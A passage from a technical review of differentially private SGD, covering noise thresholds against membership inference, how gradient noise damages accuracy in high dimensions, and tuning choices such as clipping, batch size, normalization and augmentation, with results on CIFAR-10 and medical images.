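Here κ measures how far the best attack's error rates are from those of random guessing, on a scale from 0 to about 0.71. One epoch of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 has M = 390 steps, so the threshold is σ = 0.29. With less noise, the attack detects at least half of the members while wrongly flagging at most 12% of outsiders. The threshold falls very slowly as M grows, to 0.24 for ImageNet in batches of 256 and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion images.

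This threshold is easy to meet for anyone who already uses a correct accountant. Sander and colleagues report that most of the best results use σ between 2 and 4, roughly ten times the threshold. Reaching the threshold also does not make a run private. When Ertan and van Dijk applied an accountant for shuffled batches to runs exactly at the threshold, ε was at least 11 in every setting, even after one epoch.

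They also trained models with noise at the threshold to show what it costs in accuracy. These are their results for CIFAR-10 after 25 epochs of shuffled training with ResNet-18, a standard image network:

| Batch size | σ | ε is at least | Accuracy without noise or clipping | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 219 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.36 | 153 | 77.9% | 67.0% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 107 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

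Ertan and van Dijk conclude that the noise limits accuracy however long the model trains. In their results, that limit seems to depend heavily on batch size. From the first row to the second, σ rises, yet the accuracy of private training improves by 24 points, because dividing by a larger batch reduces the noise on the averaged gradient by a factor of more than six. (In the last row, even training without noise does badly, since 25 epochs amount to only 300 steps.) De and colleagues reached 81.4% on the same dataset with a much higher σ and large batches.

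The tuning also exaggerates the drop in accuracy, because Ertan and van Dijk chose the learning rate and other optimizer settings for training without noise and kept them for the noisy runs, adjusting only the clipping norm. Even so, accuracy didn't drop in some settings. For example, a text classifier with 40 million weights scored 87.5% without noise and 87.8% with it. The experiments are good evidence that even a little noise hurts accuracy when batches are small, but they don't show the best accuracy that private training can reach.

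The theorem also holds for Poisson sampling, but the lower bound on κ is multiplied by 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. This is because an example has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of never entering any batch over one epoch, in which case the attacker can only guess. The threshold for σ stays the same. The accuracy experiments also included Poisson sampling, for which the program padded each batch to a fixed size with blank examples. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of private training usually differed by less than three points between the two sampling schemes.

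Ertan and van Dijk leave open how κ grows over many epochs. It cannot shrink if σ stays the same, because an attacker who sees 25 epochs can ignore 24 of them. At batch size 128 and σ = 0.29, the accountant's lower bound on ε rises from 19.5 after one epoch to 103.7 after ten.

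## Estimating the damage from noise in many dimensions

The noise of σC/B in each coordinate of the averaged gradient is small in most runs, but a network has millions of coordinates. The damage depends on the combined effect of all that noise on the loss.

### Noise longer than the gradient

A list of p independent random draws with standard deviation s has a Euclidean length of about s√p, because the p squares add up to about ps². The noise on the averaged gradient therefore has a length of about

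σC√p/B.

Before noise is added, the averaged gradient is never longer than C, because clipping limits each example's gradient to that length. It is usually much shorter, since the gradients of different examples partly cancel.

The 40-layer network that De and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 is a Wide-ResNet-40-4, which has four times the standard width and about 8.9 million weights. At ε = 8 they used σ = 9.4, C = 1 and B = 16,384, so the noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.00057. Since √p is 2,983, the whole noise vector had a length of about 1.7. At ε = 1 they used σ = 40, and the length was 7.3. In both runs, the noise in every update was longer than the average of the clipped gradients, whose length can't exceed C = 1.

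The length of the noise is a misleading measure of the damage, though numbers like these led several research groups to expect that large networks would do badly with DP-SGD. The noise points in a random direction, and its component along any fixed direction, including the gradient's, is a single normal draw with standard deviation σC/B, however many weights the network has. If the averaged gradient has a length of 0.2, for example, the noise typically changes the gradient's component along its original direction by only 0.3%.

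Nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the gradient. In this example, the noisy update points about 83 degrees away from the true gradient. Two random directions in 8.9 million dimensions are typically within 0.02 degrees of a right angle, so being seven degrees away from a right angle is a strong signal. The signal also builds up faster than the noise. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps, the signal would add up to a length of 20 and the noise to only 17, because the noise partly cancels.

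### The cost of one step

Perpendicular noise does no harm where the loss is flat. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) estimates the harm elsewhere by treating the loss around the current weights as a quadratic function. Let F be the average loss, g its gradient and s = σC/B the noise per coordinate. Let H be the Hessian, the p × p table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If clipping and the random choice of examples leave g unchanged, one step changes the loss by about

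−η g·(g + sξ) + ½η² (g + sξ)ᵀ H (g + sξ).

Averaging over the noise removes every term that contains ξ only once. In ξᵀHξ, the product of two different coordinates of ξ averages 0 and the square of one coordinate averages 1, so only the diagonal entries of H remain. Their sum is the trace, tr(H). The expected change in the loss is therefore

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg + ½η²(σC/B)² tr(H).

The first term is the progress from following the gradient, the second is the overshoot that also occurs in ordinary training, and the third is the damage from the noise. The trace also equals the sum of the curvatures along the p perpendicular eigenvectors of H. A flat direction adds nothing to that sum, so noise along it does no damage.

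De and colleagues' run at ε = 8 used a learning rate of η = 4, which makes ½η²(σC/B)² about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows the damage for three invented patterns of curvature, each with a maximum curvature of 0.1.

| Curvature of the i-th direction | Trace | Effective dimension | Rise in loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in every direction | 890,000 | 8.9 million | 2.3 |
| 0.1/√i | 597 | 5,970 | 0.0016 |
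| 0.1/i | 1.7 | 17 | 0.000004 |

The effective dimension here is the trace divided by the largest curvature, which is the number of equally curved directions that would produce the same damage. All three rows have the same number of weights. A network that guesses at random among ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3, so with equal curvature the noise from a single step could undo everything the network had learned. With curvature that falls as 1/i, the noise from 2,000 steps would add less than 0.01 to the loss in total.

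In real networks, some directions have negative curvature, where noise lowers the expected loss. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025) tracked the eigenvalues of H during training on CIFAR-10. Some were strongly negative at the start, but the positive ones dominated.

A smaller learning rate reduces the damage, because progress is proportional to η and the damage to η². With the best possible η, the expected progress from one step is

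½‖g‖⁴ / ( gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B + (σC/B)² tr(H) ),

where Σ describes how much the gradients of different examples vary. When the last term dominates, halving the length of the gradient cuts the possible progress to a sixteenth. When the first term dominates, it cuts it only to a quarter. Noise is therefore most harmful late in training, when the average gradient has become short. In the equal-curvature case, and ignoring the term with Σ, the best step lowers the loss by 0.0027 when the gradient has length 0.2, but by only 0.00001 when it has length 0.05.

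This calculation covers one step and ignores what later steps do to the noise already in the weights. Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, followed the loss through a whole run of linear regression. They proved that when there are many weights and a comparable number of examples, the loss stays close to a predictable curve, which is the sum of the loss of noiseless training, the effect of drawing examples at random and the effect of the privacy noise. The privacy noise's effect contains a trace term for each past step, shrunk by the training since then.

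Each later step shrinks an old displacement, multiplying it by 1 − ηh in a direction with curvature h. With η = 4 and h = 0.1 this factor is 0.6, so less than 1% of the displacement remains after ten steps. Because of this shrinking, the loss in the equal-curvature case would level off about 3.7 above its minimum instead of rising by 2.3 at every step. In simulations with 1,000 weights and 1,500 examples, Lin and colleagues also saw the loss fall and then level off, at a higher value for larger σ. Their theory assumes a squared loss, a single pass through the data and no clipping, so it explains the mechanism but cannot predict the accuracy of an image network.

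### The worst case for convex losses

Someone who doesn't know the curvature can still ask how bad the damage could be. For convex losses, theorists have answered this up to constant factors. Suppose that no gradient is longer than C and that the weights must stay inside a region of width R. In 2014 Bassily and colleagues proved that the best private algorithm can leave the training loss above its minimum by an amount of order CR√(p ln(1/δ))/(εN), and that in the worst case no private algorithm does better. For the loss on new examples, the corresponding amount is of order

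CR · ( 1/√N + √(p ln(1/δ))/(εN) ),

which Bassily, Feldman, Talwar and Thakurta showed to be achievable in 2019.

The first term is the ordinary error from having only N examples, which is present even without privacy. The second term, which comes from privacy, is larger once p exceeds ε²N/ln(1/δ). For CIFAR-10 with δ = 10⁻⁵, this threshold is about 278,000 weights at ε = 8 and 4,300 at ε = 1. For the Wide-ResNet-40-4, which has 8.9 million weights, the privacy term at ε = 8 is almost six times the ordinary one.

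In the standard analysis of gradient descent, the excess loss after T steps is at most about RV/√T, where V is the typical length of the noisy gradients. When noise dominates, V is about s√p, which introduces the factor of √p. For a fixed privacy budget, s grows in proportion to √T, so T cancels and the bound becomes CR√(2p ln(1/δ))/(εN), which extra steps don't improve.

Even a cleverer private algorithm cannot avoid the √p. Bassily and colleagues used examples that are lists x_i of p numbers, each either 1/√p or −1/√p, with the loss −w·x_i for weights w of length at most 1. The best w points in the direction of the average list, so an accurate algorithm must estimate p separate averages, and each example contributes to all of them. An attacker can multiply the published weights by a target's list, entry by entry, and sum the results. Each entry gives very weak evidence that the target was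 in the data, but the evidence accumulates over p entries. The proof uses fingerprinting codes, invented to trace pirated copies, to show that any algorithm accurate enough to beat the bound would let an attacker identify at least one participant.

Bounds of this kind leave out constant factors, so they say almost nothing when p is about as large as N. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, point out that in this range a model with all its weights set to zero can satisfy the bound for linear regression. They calculated the error exactly instead, for several private algorithms. One of these adds noise once, to the loss function. With a squared loss and hardly any regularization (a penalty on large weights), the noise adds an error proportional to

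r²/(1 − r)³, where r = p/N is below 1.

This factor is 2 at r = 0.5 and 810 at r = 0.9. Using 1.8 times as many weights therefore multiplies the damage by about 400, whereas √p grows by only a third. Near r = 1, the training data barely constrain some directions, so the noise can move the weights far in those directions and increase the error on new examples. The results for noisy gradient descent cover only a fixed number of steps as p and N grow, so we can't infer from them what happens in a long run of DP-SGD.

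### When the number of weights drops out

The worst case requires data in which all p directions affect the training loss. In a generalized linear model, such as logistic regression, many directions often have no effect. The model makes its prediction from a single weighted sum of the features, w·x, so each example's gradient is a multiple of its own feature list x. All the gradients therefore lie in the space spanned by the N feature lists. The dimension of that space is the rank of the data, which is at most the smaller of N and p. Noise perpendicular to the space leaves every w·x_i unchanged, so it doesn't affect the training loss.

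Song, Steinke and colleagues (2021) proved this for convex generalized linear models in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*. They showed that noisy gradient descent has an excess training loss of order √rank/(εN) instead of √p/(εN), where rank is the rank of the feature matrix, and proved a matching lower bound. The algorithm doesn't require the directions that matter to be identified in advance. With 1,000 examples and a million features, the rank is at most 1,000, so √rank is at most 32, while √p is 1,000.

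The theorem applies only when the weights can take any value. If they must stay in a bounded region, the worst case depends on p even for generalized linear models. The usual algorithm illustrates why, since it pulls the weights back into the region after each step. Otherwise harmless noise makes the weight vector very long, and pulling it back shrinks the useful part along with the noise. Song and colleagues also studied clipping. Clipped gradient descent still minimizes a convex loss, but not the original one, and if the clipping norm is far too small, the resulting error may not shrink with more data.

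Deep networks are not generalized linear models, and their gradients can point in any direction. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the strict limit on the rank with a gradual one. To define G_k, the paper picks k directions, the same for all values of the weights, and removes the part of the average loss's gradient that lies along them. G_k is the greatest length that can remain for any weights when the directions are chosen to make that maximum as small as possible. G_0 is the greatest length of the whole gradient, and G_p is 0.

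If G_k falls at least as fast as G_0/k^c for some c above ½, and the loss is convex, the excess training loss is of order

G_0 R · ( √ln(1/δ)/(εN) )^(2c/(1 + 2c)),

where R is now the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The number of weights does not appear at all. For CIFAR-10's N at ε = 8 and c = 1, the factor after G_0 R is about 0.0004, while the worst-case bound for 8.9 million weights gives 0.025. Both figures omit constant factors, so only the size of the gap means anything.

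The proof starts from the fact that, for a convex loss, the excess loss at the current weights is at most the gradient times the distance to the best weights. Li and colleagues divided the space into blocks whose dimensions double. In a block with m dimensions, the distance due to noise grows as √m, but the gradient shrinks as m^(−c). When c is above ½, their product falls from one block to the next, so the sum over all the blocks stays small. Separating only the k important directions from the rest would not be enough, because noise moves the weights a distance of order √p in the remaining directions, and the bound would again depend on √p.

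Some evidence suggests that real gradients are concentrated in this way. Li and colleagues found that a few principal directions account for most of the gradient when language models are fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task. In *Bypassing the Ambient Dimension*, Zhou, Wu and Banerjee (2020) trained a network with about 130,000 weights from scratch on the MNIST handwritten digits. Its gradients stayed close to a space of far fewer dimensions, even with DP-SGD at σ = 1 and σ = 2.

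This is a good explanation of why large networks still work despite the noise, but it is not a proof. The theorem assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. It also assumes at least on the order of N² steps with one example each, whereas De and colleagues took about 2,000 steps with large batches.

### Whether small networks do better

Abadi and colleagues had already tested the effect of size in 2016 by varying the number of hidden units in a small network for handwritten digits. Adding units did not lower the accuracy of private training. The belief that small networks are better still remained common. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Model Size on Differential Private Classification* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argued for it with an experiment and a theorem.

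The experiment compared two standard image networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 5, and the 50-layer network did clearly worse on test images than the 18-layer one. Both private networks reportedly reached 98% accuracy on the training images. De and colleagues reached only 81.5% with a larger privacy budget and much more tuning, so something about the earlier result is probably wrong. The theorem shows that a simple classifier approaches random guessing as the dimension grows, but it concerns noise added to the features of every example, while DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients.

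De and colleagues' results are a better test. They trained both the 40-layer version of their network and a 16-layer version with about 2.7 million weights. The noise lengths below follow from their values of σ and B, with C = 1.

| ε | 16 layers: accuracy | 16 layers: noise length | 40 layers: accuracy | 40 layers: noise length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 4.0 | 56.4% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 64.9% | 2.4 | 65.9% | 4.4 |
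| 3 | 69.2% | 2.0 | 70.7% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 71.9% | 1.6 | 73.5% | 2.9 |
| 6 | 77.0% | 1.2 | 78.8% | 2.2 |
| 8 | 79.5% | 1.2 | 81.4% | 1.7 |

The larger network received noise 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the smaller network did, yet it was more accurate at every privacy budget except ε = 1, where the difference of 0.4 points is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The length of the noise alone therefore does not determine accuracy.

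The comparison isn't quite fair, because the larger network was also trained with batches four times as large and twice as many altered copies of each image (random crops and mirror images). In a separate experiment, De and colleagues kept σ at 2 and the batch size at 4,096 for networks of 16 to 100 layers, and tracked accuracy as ε rose during training. Without altered copies, the 16-layer network was the most accurate while ε was small, and some of the deeper ones overtook it only at values of ε too large to offer real protection. With 16 copies per image, the 40-layer network was already well ahead at ε = 8.

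The best network size depends on the privacy budget and the rest of the training method. Deeper networks learned more slowly under noise, and a small budget ends training before they catch up. For a CIFAR-10 baseline, it makes sense to try both sizes at ε = 1 or 2 and to prefer the larger network above ε = 2.

### Adding noise to fewer coordinates

If most of the noise falls in directions that hardly matter, removing it from those directions should do no harm and might help. Zhou and colleagues tried this with about 100 public examples, which need no privacy protection. At each step, they computed the gradients of the public examples and found the k directions that captured most of them. They then added the usual noise to the private gradient and kept only the part of the result along those k directions. The projection is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee stays the same. For a network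 with 130,000 weights, keeping 50 directions would make the noise vector 51 times shorter.

In Zhou and colleagues' error bounds, k replaces p, and the bounds include an additional error that shrinks as the public set grows. They report substantially better accuracy than DP-SGD at small ε. The method relies on public examples that closely resemble the private ones, and in the experiments the "public" examples were a random sample of the same dataset. They chose public data because the private methods they knew for finding the directions have errors that grow with √p, and they wanted to avoid that growth.

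Zhang and Xie (2026), in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, use no public data. Their method first runs ordinary DP-SGD and scores each weight by its average squared noisy gradient minus the known variance of the noise. It then freezes the low-scoring weights and trains the rest, so only those receive further noise. The scoring is post-processing and uses no additional privacy budget, but the first phase uses part of the budget. In one measurement, 10% of the weights accounted for 86% of the squared length of the gradient.

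These are their results on CIFAR-10, with De and colleagues' better network at each budget for comparison:

| ε | DP-SGD on all weights | Random subset | Subset chosen by score | De and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| 8 | 68.5% | 72.3% | 72.8% | 81.4% |

Most of the gain over the paper's own DP-SGD baseline came from choosing weights at random, and using the scores to choose them added only 0.5 to 1.4 points. It's also doubtful that less noise explains the gain. At ε = 8, training a random 80% of the weights in the second phase gave 72.4%, about four points more than training all of them, but this shortens the noise vector by only 11%. More likely, the baseline's settings were poorly chosen. The result at ε = 1 is still impressive, at more than seven points above De and colleagues' result, and is worth testing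 against a well-tuned baseline on the same network.

Zhang and Xie also propose a rule for when freezing weights helps. It compares the squared length of the gradient that freezing discards with the expected squared length of the noise that it avoids:

‖g_frozen‖² < (p − k)(σC/B)².

De and colleagues' run at ε = 8 reached 81.4% accuracy, although by this rule, freezing every weight would have been better. The total squared length of the noise was 2.9, while that of the gradient was at most 1. The problem is that the rule counts noise equally in flat and curved directions, whereas the trace formula counts it in proportion to the curvature.

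Another approach keeps all the coordinates but makes the noise from different steps partly cancel. *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* uses estimates of the Hessian's eigenvalues to decide how the noise at each step depends on the noise at earlier steps. For a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy by one to two points over both DP-SGD and an earlier method with correlated noise. This modest gain fits the theory, since the method uses the curvature directly.

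In *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise*, Nishikawa, Takakura and Hasegawa (2026) replaced noisy gradients with a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. Its first part turns each private example into a short list of numbers. The method clips these lists, averages them and adds noise once, and the second part turns the noisy average into a full set of weights. The hypernetwork learns from many public datasets, so only the noisy average uses any of the privacy budget. The noise has as many coordinates as the short list, and because it is added only once, privacy loss does not add up over thousands of steps.

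In a theoretical comparison of the two approaches on linear regression where only a few weights matter much, the hypernetwork's error goes to zero when N grows faster than p but more slowly than p^1.5, while DP-SGD's error does not. This result exaggerates the weakness of DP-SGD because it assumes a clipping norm at least proportional to p. Typical gradients in that problem are only about √p long at the start, so a sensible user would clip much lower and add much less noise.

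Nishikawa and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on 30,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, then adapted an image generator to private sets of just 128 other pictures from the same collection. The quality of the images from DP-SGD fell sharply as ε dropped below 16, while the hypernetwork's results hardly changed down to about ε = 1. DP-SGD is weakest in this setting because the noise on an average over 128 examples is about 390 times as large as over 50,000. Nishikawa and colleagues have not tested the method on classification or on larger private datasets.

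## Tuning DP-SGD and finding what costs accuracy

The settings of a DP-SGD run can matter as much as its privacy budget. De and colleagues trained their 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 in six versions, adding one change at a time and tuning the learning rate and σ for each. They trained on 45,000 images and measured validation accuracy on another 5,000.

| Version | Validation accuracy | Training accuracy |
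|---|---|---|
| No normalization layers, batches of 256 | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| + group normalization | 66.3% | 67.9% |
| + batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | 73.4% |
| + weight standardization | 71.2% | 74.7% |
| + 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% | 79.4% |
| + averaging the weights over many steps | 79.7% | 81.5% |

Each row includes the changes from the rows above it, so each gain depends partly on the order in which the changes were added. De and colleagues shuffled the data but computed ε as if they had used Poisson sampling, so the true ε may be above 8.

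With ordinary training, this network exceeds 95% accuracy. The private versions score lower because they fail to learn the training images. Overfitting is not the cause, since training accuracy is never more than 3.5 points above validation accuracy. Weight decay and dropout, two common remedies for overfitting, therefore lowered both accuracies.

### Clipping norm

If the clipping norm C is too large, the noise is too large relative to the gradients, because the noise grows with C while gradients already shorter than C stay the same. If C is too small, clipping distorts the average gradient. Suppose a model has one weight w, the loss on each example is ½(w − x)², and the three examples have x = 0, 0 and 9. The best w is the mean, 3, where the gradients are 3, 3 and −6 and add up to zero. Clipping with C = 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1, so training moves w away from 3 and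 settles at w = 0.5, even without noise.

With a smaller learning rate, training reaches the same wrong point more slowly. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that this bias from clipping is unavoidable in the worst case. Up to constant factors, training stalls where the squared length of the true gradient is min(v, v²/C²), where v is the variance of the gradients across examples and C is the clipping threshold. *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) measured the bias on two datasets. As training went on, the average clipped gradient shrank but moved further from the true average, so the models ended up away from the optimum.

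Even so, *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) points out that DP-SGD often works well with a small C. The bias depends on how lopsided the gradients are. If the three examples had been 0, 3 and 6, the clipped gradients at w = 3 would have been 1, 0 and −1, and clipping would not have moved the best weight.

Once C is smaller than the norm of every gradient in the batch, lowering it further shrinks the signal and the noise in the same proportion, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate η. Someone who cuts C without raising η may therefore see slow training and wrongly blame the clipping. De and colleagues avoided this by dividing the noisy sum by C, which made the best η the same for every C up to 1. They then fixed C at 1 for all their experiments and tuned only η.

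That is a sensible default, though some models need a larger C. Mokhtari and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 10, and 10 worked best in four of their experiments. Some methods adapt the clipping during training so that no one has to choose C, but results so far are mixed. In *DP-MacAdam*, Tasnim, Sankar and Kosut (2026) tested one such method, AdaClip, on CIFAR-10, and it did no better than random guessing at ε of about 1 and below. Their own method, which combines adaptive clipping with the Adam optimizer, beat Adam with a fixed C by about one point at most and did worse at the smallest ε.

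### Learning rate

If the learning rate is too high, the noise moves the weights further than later steps can correct, and the loss levels off early. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020), Tramèr and Boneh found that the best learning rate for DP-SGD was about a tenth of the best one for clipped training without noise. De and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and saw no benefit from lowering it during training.

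Too low a learning rate is easier to miss, because the low accuracy looks like the price of privacy. Tasnim and colleagues' results for plain DP-SGD are a good example. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 for five epochs:

| ε | DP-SGD | Adam with the same clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 43.8% | 58.9% |
| 2.45 | 43.7% | 54.6% |
| 0.66 | 43.6% | 49.9% |

Tripling the noise barely lowered DP-SGD's accuracy, so noise can't explain why it reached only 44%. Its steps were probably too short. With C = 1, η = 0.1 and about 490 steps, the clipped gradients could move the weights a total distance of at most 49. In De and colleagues' run at ε = 8, with η = 4 and about 2,000 steps, the limit was 8,000. Adam, which rescales its steps, learned much faster, and its accuracy did fall as the noise grew.

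Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2025) report the same symptom in *Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering*. Their DP-SGD baseline, a transformer trained from scratch on handwritten digits, scored 89.0% at both ε = 1 and ε = 8. Their method averages each example's gradients over several past steps before clipping, which makes the gradients vary less, and then filters the noisy result. It raised accuracy to about 92% at both values of ε. Less clipping bias may explain part of that gain, but the baseline needed a wider search over learning rates first, because its accuracy didn't change with ε.

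### Batch size and number of steps

In theory, the noise added to the averaged gradient hardly depends on the batch size, but in practice very small batches give lower accuracy. In the ablation, increasing the batch size from 256 to 4,096 images raised accuracy by 3.7 points. For the 16-layer version of the network, increasing it from 256 to 16,384 raised accuracy by about 8 points.

The likely reason is that ε rises sharply at low σ. At ε = 8, training with a batch size of 256 would require σ = 2 only if it ran for about 260,000 steps, or nearly 1,500 epochs, so any run of reasonable length uses less noise.

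Larger batches need a higher learning rate. Tramèr and Boneh raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and found similar accuracy over a range of batch sizes. De and colleagues found that this rule works up to a certain batch size, after which the best learning rate stays constant. Beyond about the same size, the best number of steps also stops falling, so each further doubling of the batch doubles the computation. They suggest batches of about 2,048 for this dataset when computing time is limited.

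With the batch size and the budget fixed, σ and the number of steps T determine each other. Too few steps leave the network undertrained, while too many raise σ until the added noise outweighs the benefit of more training. For the 16-layer network at ε = 8, with batches of 4,096 and no altered copies, the best values were σ ≈ 3.0 and T ≈ 2,500, or about 230 epochs. Training accuracy peaked at the same point as validation accuracy. In ordinary training it would have kept rising, so a peak in training accuracy is a clear sign that noise is limiting the run.

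The best number of steps, T, was roughly proportional to ε when the other settings stayed the same. This gives a quick way to adapt a tuned run to a new privacy budget. For example, halving ε means halving T and raising σ by about 40%.

### Normalization, augmentation and averaging

Group normalization brought the largest gain in the ablation, 15.5 points. It splits the channels of one image's activations into groups and rescales each group to a standard mean and spread. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input. De and colleagues stress that the normalization must go inside the block, where it keeps the blocks' outputs from growing with depth, so that a deep network can learn from the start.

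The benefit is largely speed. Tramèr and Boneh trained a linear classifier without privacy on fixed image features. After 20 epochs it reached 58.0% on CIFAR-10 without normalization and 67.8% with group normalization. Rescaling each channel by its mean and variance over the whole training set gave 70.7%, close to the 71.1% that the model reached in the end. Private training has a limited number of steps, so speed turns into accuracy. (Statistics from the whole training set use some of the privacy budget, while group normalization uses none.)

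Weight standardization, which rescales the weights that feed each unit of a convolutional layer, added 1.2 points, little more than the variation between repeated runs. Another option is to replace the usual activation function with tanh, whose output stays between −1 and 1. *DPMLBench* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that tanh and group normalization each reduced the loss of accuracy, but that using both together did harm. Such changes are therefore worth testing separately as well as in combination.

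Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. The usual method, which uses one new copy of each image per step, made DP-SGD less accurate. De and colleagues think the random changes add variance to the gradient, so the network needs more steps than the budget allows. They solved this by computing the gradients of 16 copies of each image, averaging them, and clipping the average.

Combining an image's 16 gradients before clipping does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because each image still contributes a single vector of length at most C. If the 16 gradients were clipped separately and then added, one image could change the sum by as much as 16C, and the noise would have to be 16 times as large to give the same guarantee.

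An invented example shows how the averaging helps. Suppose the gradient of each copy has a part of length 3 that all the copies share and a perpendicular part of length 4 that depends on the crop. Its total length is 5, so clipping it to length 1 shrinks the shared part to length 0.6. Averaging 16 copies first shrinks the crop-dependent part to about 1 and the total length to about 3.2. Clipping then leaves the shared part with length 0.95, which is more than 50% larger than without averaging, while the added noise stays the same.

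In the ablation, this raised accuracy by 7.2 points, and accuracy on the 16-layer network kept improving up to 32 copies. Using more copies also increases computing time, since 16 copies require 16 times as many gradients.

Averaging the weights over many steps takes almost no extra compute. The noise in the weights differs from step to step, so it partly cancels in the average. Averaging raised accuracy by 1.3 points and cut the standard deviation between runs from 0.9 to 0.2, which also makes later comparisons easier.

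### Fixed features that learn faster

If the number of useful steps is limited, a model that needs fewer steps has an advantage. Tramèr and Boneh tested this with a ScatterNet, which transforms an image using a fixed set of wavelets. These are small wave-shaped filters that respond to edges and textures. The transform doesn't depend on the training data, so it uses no privacy budget. It turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 15,552 features, and DP-SGD trains only the classifier that takes those features as input.

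At ε = 3, a linear classifier on these features reached 67.0% accuracy, and a small convolutional network on the same features reached 69.3%. The best ordinary convolutional network, which learned its own features from the pixels, reached 59.2%. Models on the fixed features were also much easier to tune. The linear classifier's worst result in the search was 59.5%, slightly above the ordinary network's best result. The ordinary network's worst result was 39.4%.

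The number of weights does not explain why the linear classifier did better than the convolutional network. For handwritten digits, the linear classifier had more weights, 40,000 against 26,000. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was larger, with 551,000 weights against 155,000, but shrinking it to 168,000 hardly changed its accuracy.

To find the cause, Tramèr and Boneh trained each model with and without noise, at a low and a high learning rate, always with clipping. At the high rate, every model learned quickly without noise and did badly with it. At the low rate, noise made little difference to any model, and the models with fixed features learned faster than the ordinary network with or without noise. DP-SGD needs the low rate, so the ordinary network ran out of privacy budget before it had learned good features.

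More data buys more steps at the same ε and σ. Tramèr and Boneh added up to 500,000 similar images and found that the ordinary network needed about ten times as much private data to overtake the fixed features. That estimate depends on the training methods of 2020. With the changes in the ablation, De and colleagues overtook the fixed features at ε = 3 using CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images:

| ε | Fixed wavelet features | De and colleagues' better network |
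|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 70.7% |

The fixed features still give higher accuracy at ε = 1 and 2, but the linear classifier trained on them reaches only about 71% even without privacy. They make a good baseline at small ε because the classifier is quick to train and hard to tune badly.

### The same changes on medical images

Mokhtari and colleagues repeated the sequence at ε = 3 on two medical image datasets, keeping a change for later steps only if it had helped. CheXpert has about 224,000 chest X-rays, and EyePACS has about 35,000 training photographs of retinas, graded for damage from diabetes. The table shows their results for a small convolutional network on ScatterNet features. The medical scores are AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.

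| Change | Chest X-rays (AUC) | Retinas (AUC) | CIFAR-10 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 57.1% | 55.2% |
| Best normalization | 81.0% | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 instead of 1,024 | 81.5% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Weight standardization | 82.1% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Altered copies | 81.4% | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| Weight averaging | 82.2% | 66.7% | 68.1% |

Normalization helped everywhere. The other changes had inconsistent effects, and most moved the score by less than a point. For classifiers using features from networks already trained on public images, adding altered copies of the images usually helped on the X-rays but usually made no difference or hurt on the retinal images.

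This is good evidence against copying the CIFAR-10 settings to another dataset, but weaker evidence that the techniques fail there. Mokhtari and colleagues kept the number of epochs at 20, so larger batches meant fewer steps. On the retinal images, 20 epochs are about 690 steps with batches of 1,024 but only 170 with batches of 4,096. When they trained for more epochs, larger batches did help the ScatterNet model on that dataset. Mokhtari and colleagues also used 4 or 8 altered copies instead of 16 and a default learning rate for Adam, whereas De and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every version. The random crops may also suit CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles better than retinal images.

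### Rare examples

Better settings can reduce the accuracy lost to noise, clipping and slow learning. But the privacy guarantee itself also reduces accuracy, whichever DP method is used. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the most accurate models have to memorise some of their training labels, and DP limits this memorisation.

He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few are common and many are rare, so a training set of n examples contains many subpopulations that appear only once. Some of these will almost never appear again. Others each make up about 1/n of all data, and there are enough of them to affect accuracy on new examples. A learner can't tell from a single example which kind it has seen, so the best strategy is to fit the labels of all these examples, even though some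 won't help.

Feldman defines the memorization of an example as the probability that the model gives its correct label after training with the example, minus the same probability after training without it. If there are ten classes and nothing else in the data hints at the label, the probability without the example is 10%. The definition of DP then limits the probability with the example to about 27% at ε = 1, 74% at ε = 2 and 96% at ε = 3.

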